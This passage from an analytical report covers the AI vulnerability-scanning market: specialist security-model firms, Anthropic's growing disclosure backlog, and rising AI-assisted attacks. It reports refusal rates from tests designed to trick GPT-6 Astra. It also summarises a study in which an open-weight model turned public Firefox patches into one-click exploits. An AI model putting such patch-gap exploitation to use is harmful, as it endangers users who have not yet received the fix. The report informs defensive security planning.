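The other reason for a security company to own a model is that it may not have access to the strongest ones. Claude Security's customers have benefited from Mythos 5 since August, but The Next Web (2026) noted that they get no wider access to the model. A competing scanner company therefore cannot use this arrangement to build its own product on Mythos 5. The restriction is now less of a problem for customers than it was in April, but it is arguably worse for depthfirst, because a direct competitor sells scans by a model that depthfirst may not be able to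 rent.

Even a widely available model can refuse security work. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it refuses a broader range of requests from accounts flagged as risky. These limits are meant to stop attackers, but they can also block defenders, who need the same kind of exploit to prove that a flaw is real. A company that runs its own model can decide which customers get those exploits.

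A specialist can also combine models from several suppliers, while Claude Security uses only Claude. The strongest evidence for combining models is Echo's test, in which three models found mostly different issues in the same code. The result supports depthfirst's practice of sending each task to the model that suits it, but a company can do that using only other companies' models.

### Corma, a second bet on specialised models

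Investors were still funding specialised security models in the summer. On 10 August Corma, a company founded in 2025 with offices in Tel Aviv and San Francisco, announced $60 million in seed funding. Sequoia Capital led the round, joined by Coatue and by Khosla Ventures, which had led RunSybil's round in March. *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the announcement gave no valuation. The sum is very large for a first round and equals half of what depthfirst had raised in total by then.

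Corma had deployed its first model six weeks earlier, at unnamed companies in healthcare, finance, energy and retail. It says the model cut these companies' response time to threats by 94%. Corma did not explain how it measured this, and the companies may have seen few serious incidents in six weeks.

The reasoning behind the round counts against depthfirst's thesis, even though the round itself seems to support it. Alon Pluda, Corma's chief executive, argued that general-purpose models are good at writing code, spotting bugs and reasoning through many steps, and that these skills carry over directly to attack. Most defence, in his view, consists of searching logs and audit records for the one entry that matters and staying consistent over thousands of actions, and has nothing to do with code. Corma therefore trains its models for work at which it thinks general-purpose models are weak.

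depthfirst trains its models to find flaws in code, which on Pluda's account is what the general-purpose models already do well. Corma's investors may be right about specialised models for reading logs even if depthfirst turns out to be wrong about specialised models for reading code.

### More reports than fixes

Reporting a flaw doesn't protect users until someone fixes it and they install the fix. Anthropic publishes a running count of the vulnerabilities it has disclosed to open-source projects. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) records the figures for May, and the later figures come from Anthropic (2026).

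| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

In those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 vulnerabilities a day and learned of about three patches a day. The true number of patches is probably higher, since maintainers don't have to tell Anthropic about them. Many of the reports were also recent, but the backlog still roughly tripled.

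pancake's account shows where the time goes. He had to reproduce each bug, judge its impact, find the change that introduced it, check whether a fix covered related cases, and write an advisory. Anthropic's proposed patches often needed rework. Some fixed the symptom and left the cause, some ignored a design decision, and some left similar bugs in nearby code. radare2's policy is to fix and disclose known vulnerabilities within 24 hours, which one person could not do for 372 of them.

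His employer, the mobile security company NowSecure, gave him a couple of weeks for the job. Using agents that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Astra and a DeepSeek model, he fixed about 200 flaws in four days. That is nearly a third of the number of patches Anthropic knew of across 680 projects on 2 November. A maintainer with paid time and good tools can evidently work very quickly, but most volunteers have neither.

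This shift could help depthfirst, which has always sold fixes as well as findings. FFmpeg's maintainers applied all of its first 12 patches, according to the company, whereas pancake had to revise many of Anthropic's. The comparison is rough, because the projects differ and 12 patches is a small sample, but a customer with a long backlog would value patches that need no rework. For radare2, however, general-purpose models and pancake's own judgement were enough.

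### Fixes that give the flaw away

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainers privately, and both sides keep it secret until a fix is ready, a period called an embargo. The secret is hard to keep in open-source projects because the fix appears in the public code, often days or weeks before users receive a new version. If the invoice service were open source, anyone who saw a new line checking who owns an invoice could tell where the flaw had been.

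Few attackers used to have the skill and patience to work backwards from such clues. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents have changed this. If an agent can turn a public hint into a working exploit, an embargo protects users much less, and projects have to write and release their fixes faster.

Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, used GLM-5.3 on security fixes that were already in Firefox's public code but had not yet reached users. The model produced working exploits for six releases, each needing only one click from the victim and costing roughly $1,000. Because GLM-5.3 is open-weight, no supplier can cut off an attacker who does the same.

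How much this matters to depthfirst's customers depends on how they deliver their software. A firm that runs its own web service keeps its code private and can deploy a fix within hours of merging it, while a firm whose software other people install has to publish the update and wait for users to install it. A faster scanner can even increase the risk for the second kind of firm if it produces fixes faster than the firm can release them.

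### The rise in attacks

Software makers issued patches at a record rate in 2026, but for months officials saw no matching rise in attacks. They had still seen none in September, when *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported a warning from Dave Chismon of the NCSC that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Experts had still not observed a corresponding increase in exploitation, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

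Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC changed its assessment and reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers combine freely available hacking frameworks, which security testers originally built for their own use, with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, names Artex as the most prominent framework and says it was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

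Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes a run of critical disclosures that people had by then begun to call "Black October", and cites a report that incident responders were under strain.

All this should increase spending on security, but only part of that spending would go to products like depthfirst's. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks were new, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. A company can install updates and withdraw old passwords without an AI that searches for unknown flaws. But depthfirst's product does fit one of the agency's examples well, an unprotected API that might once have gone unnoticed for years and can now be found in minutes. The invoice service's missing ownership check is a flaw of that kind.

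depthfirst itself seems to have made little news in these months. No further funding round, new model, major customer or senior departure appears to have become public between September and early December, though a private company can raise money or lose staff without announcing either. It did keep adding competitors' new models to dfbench.
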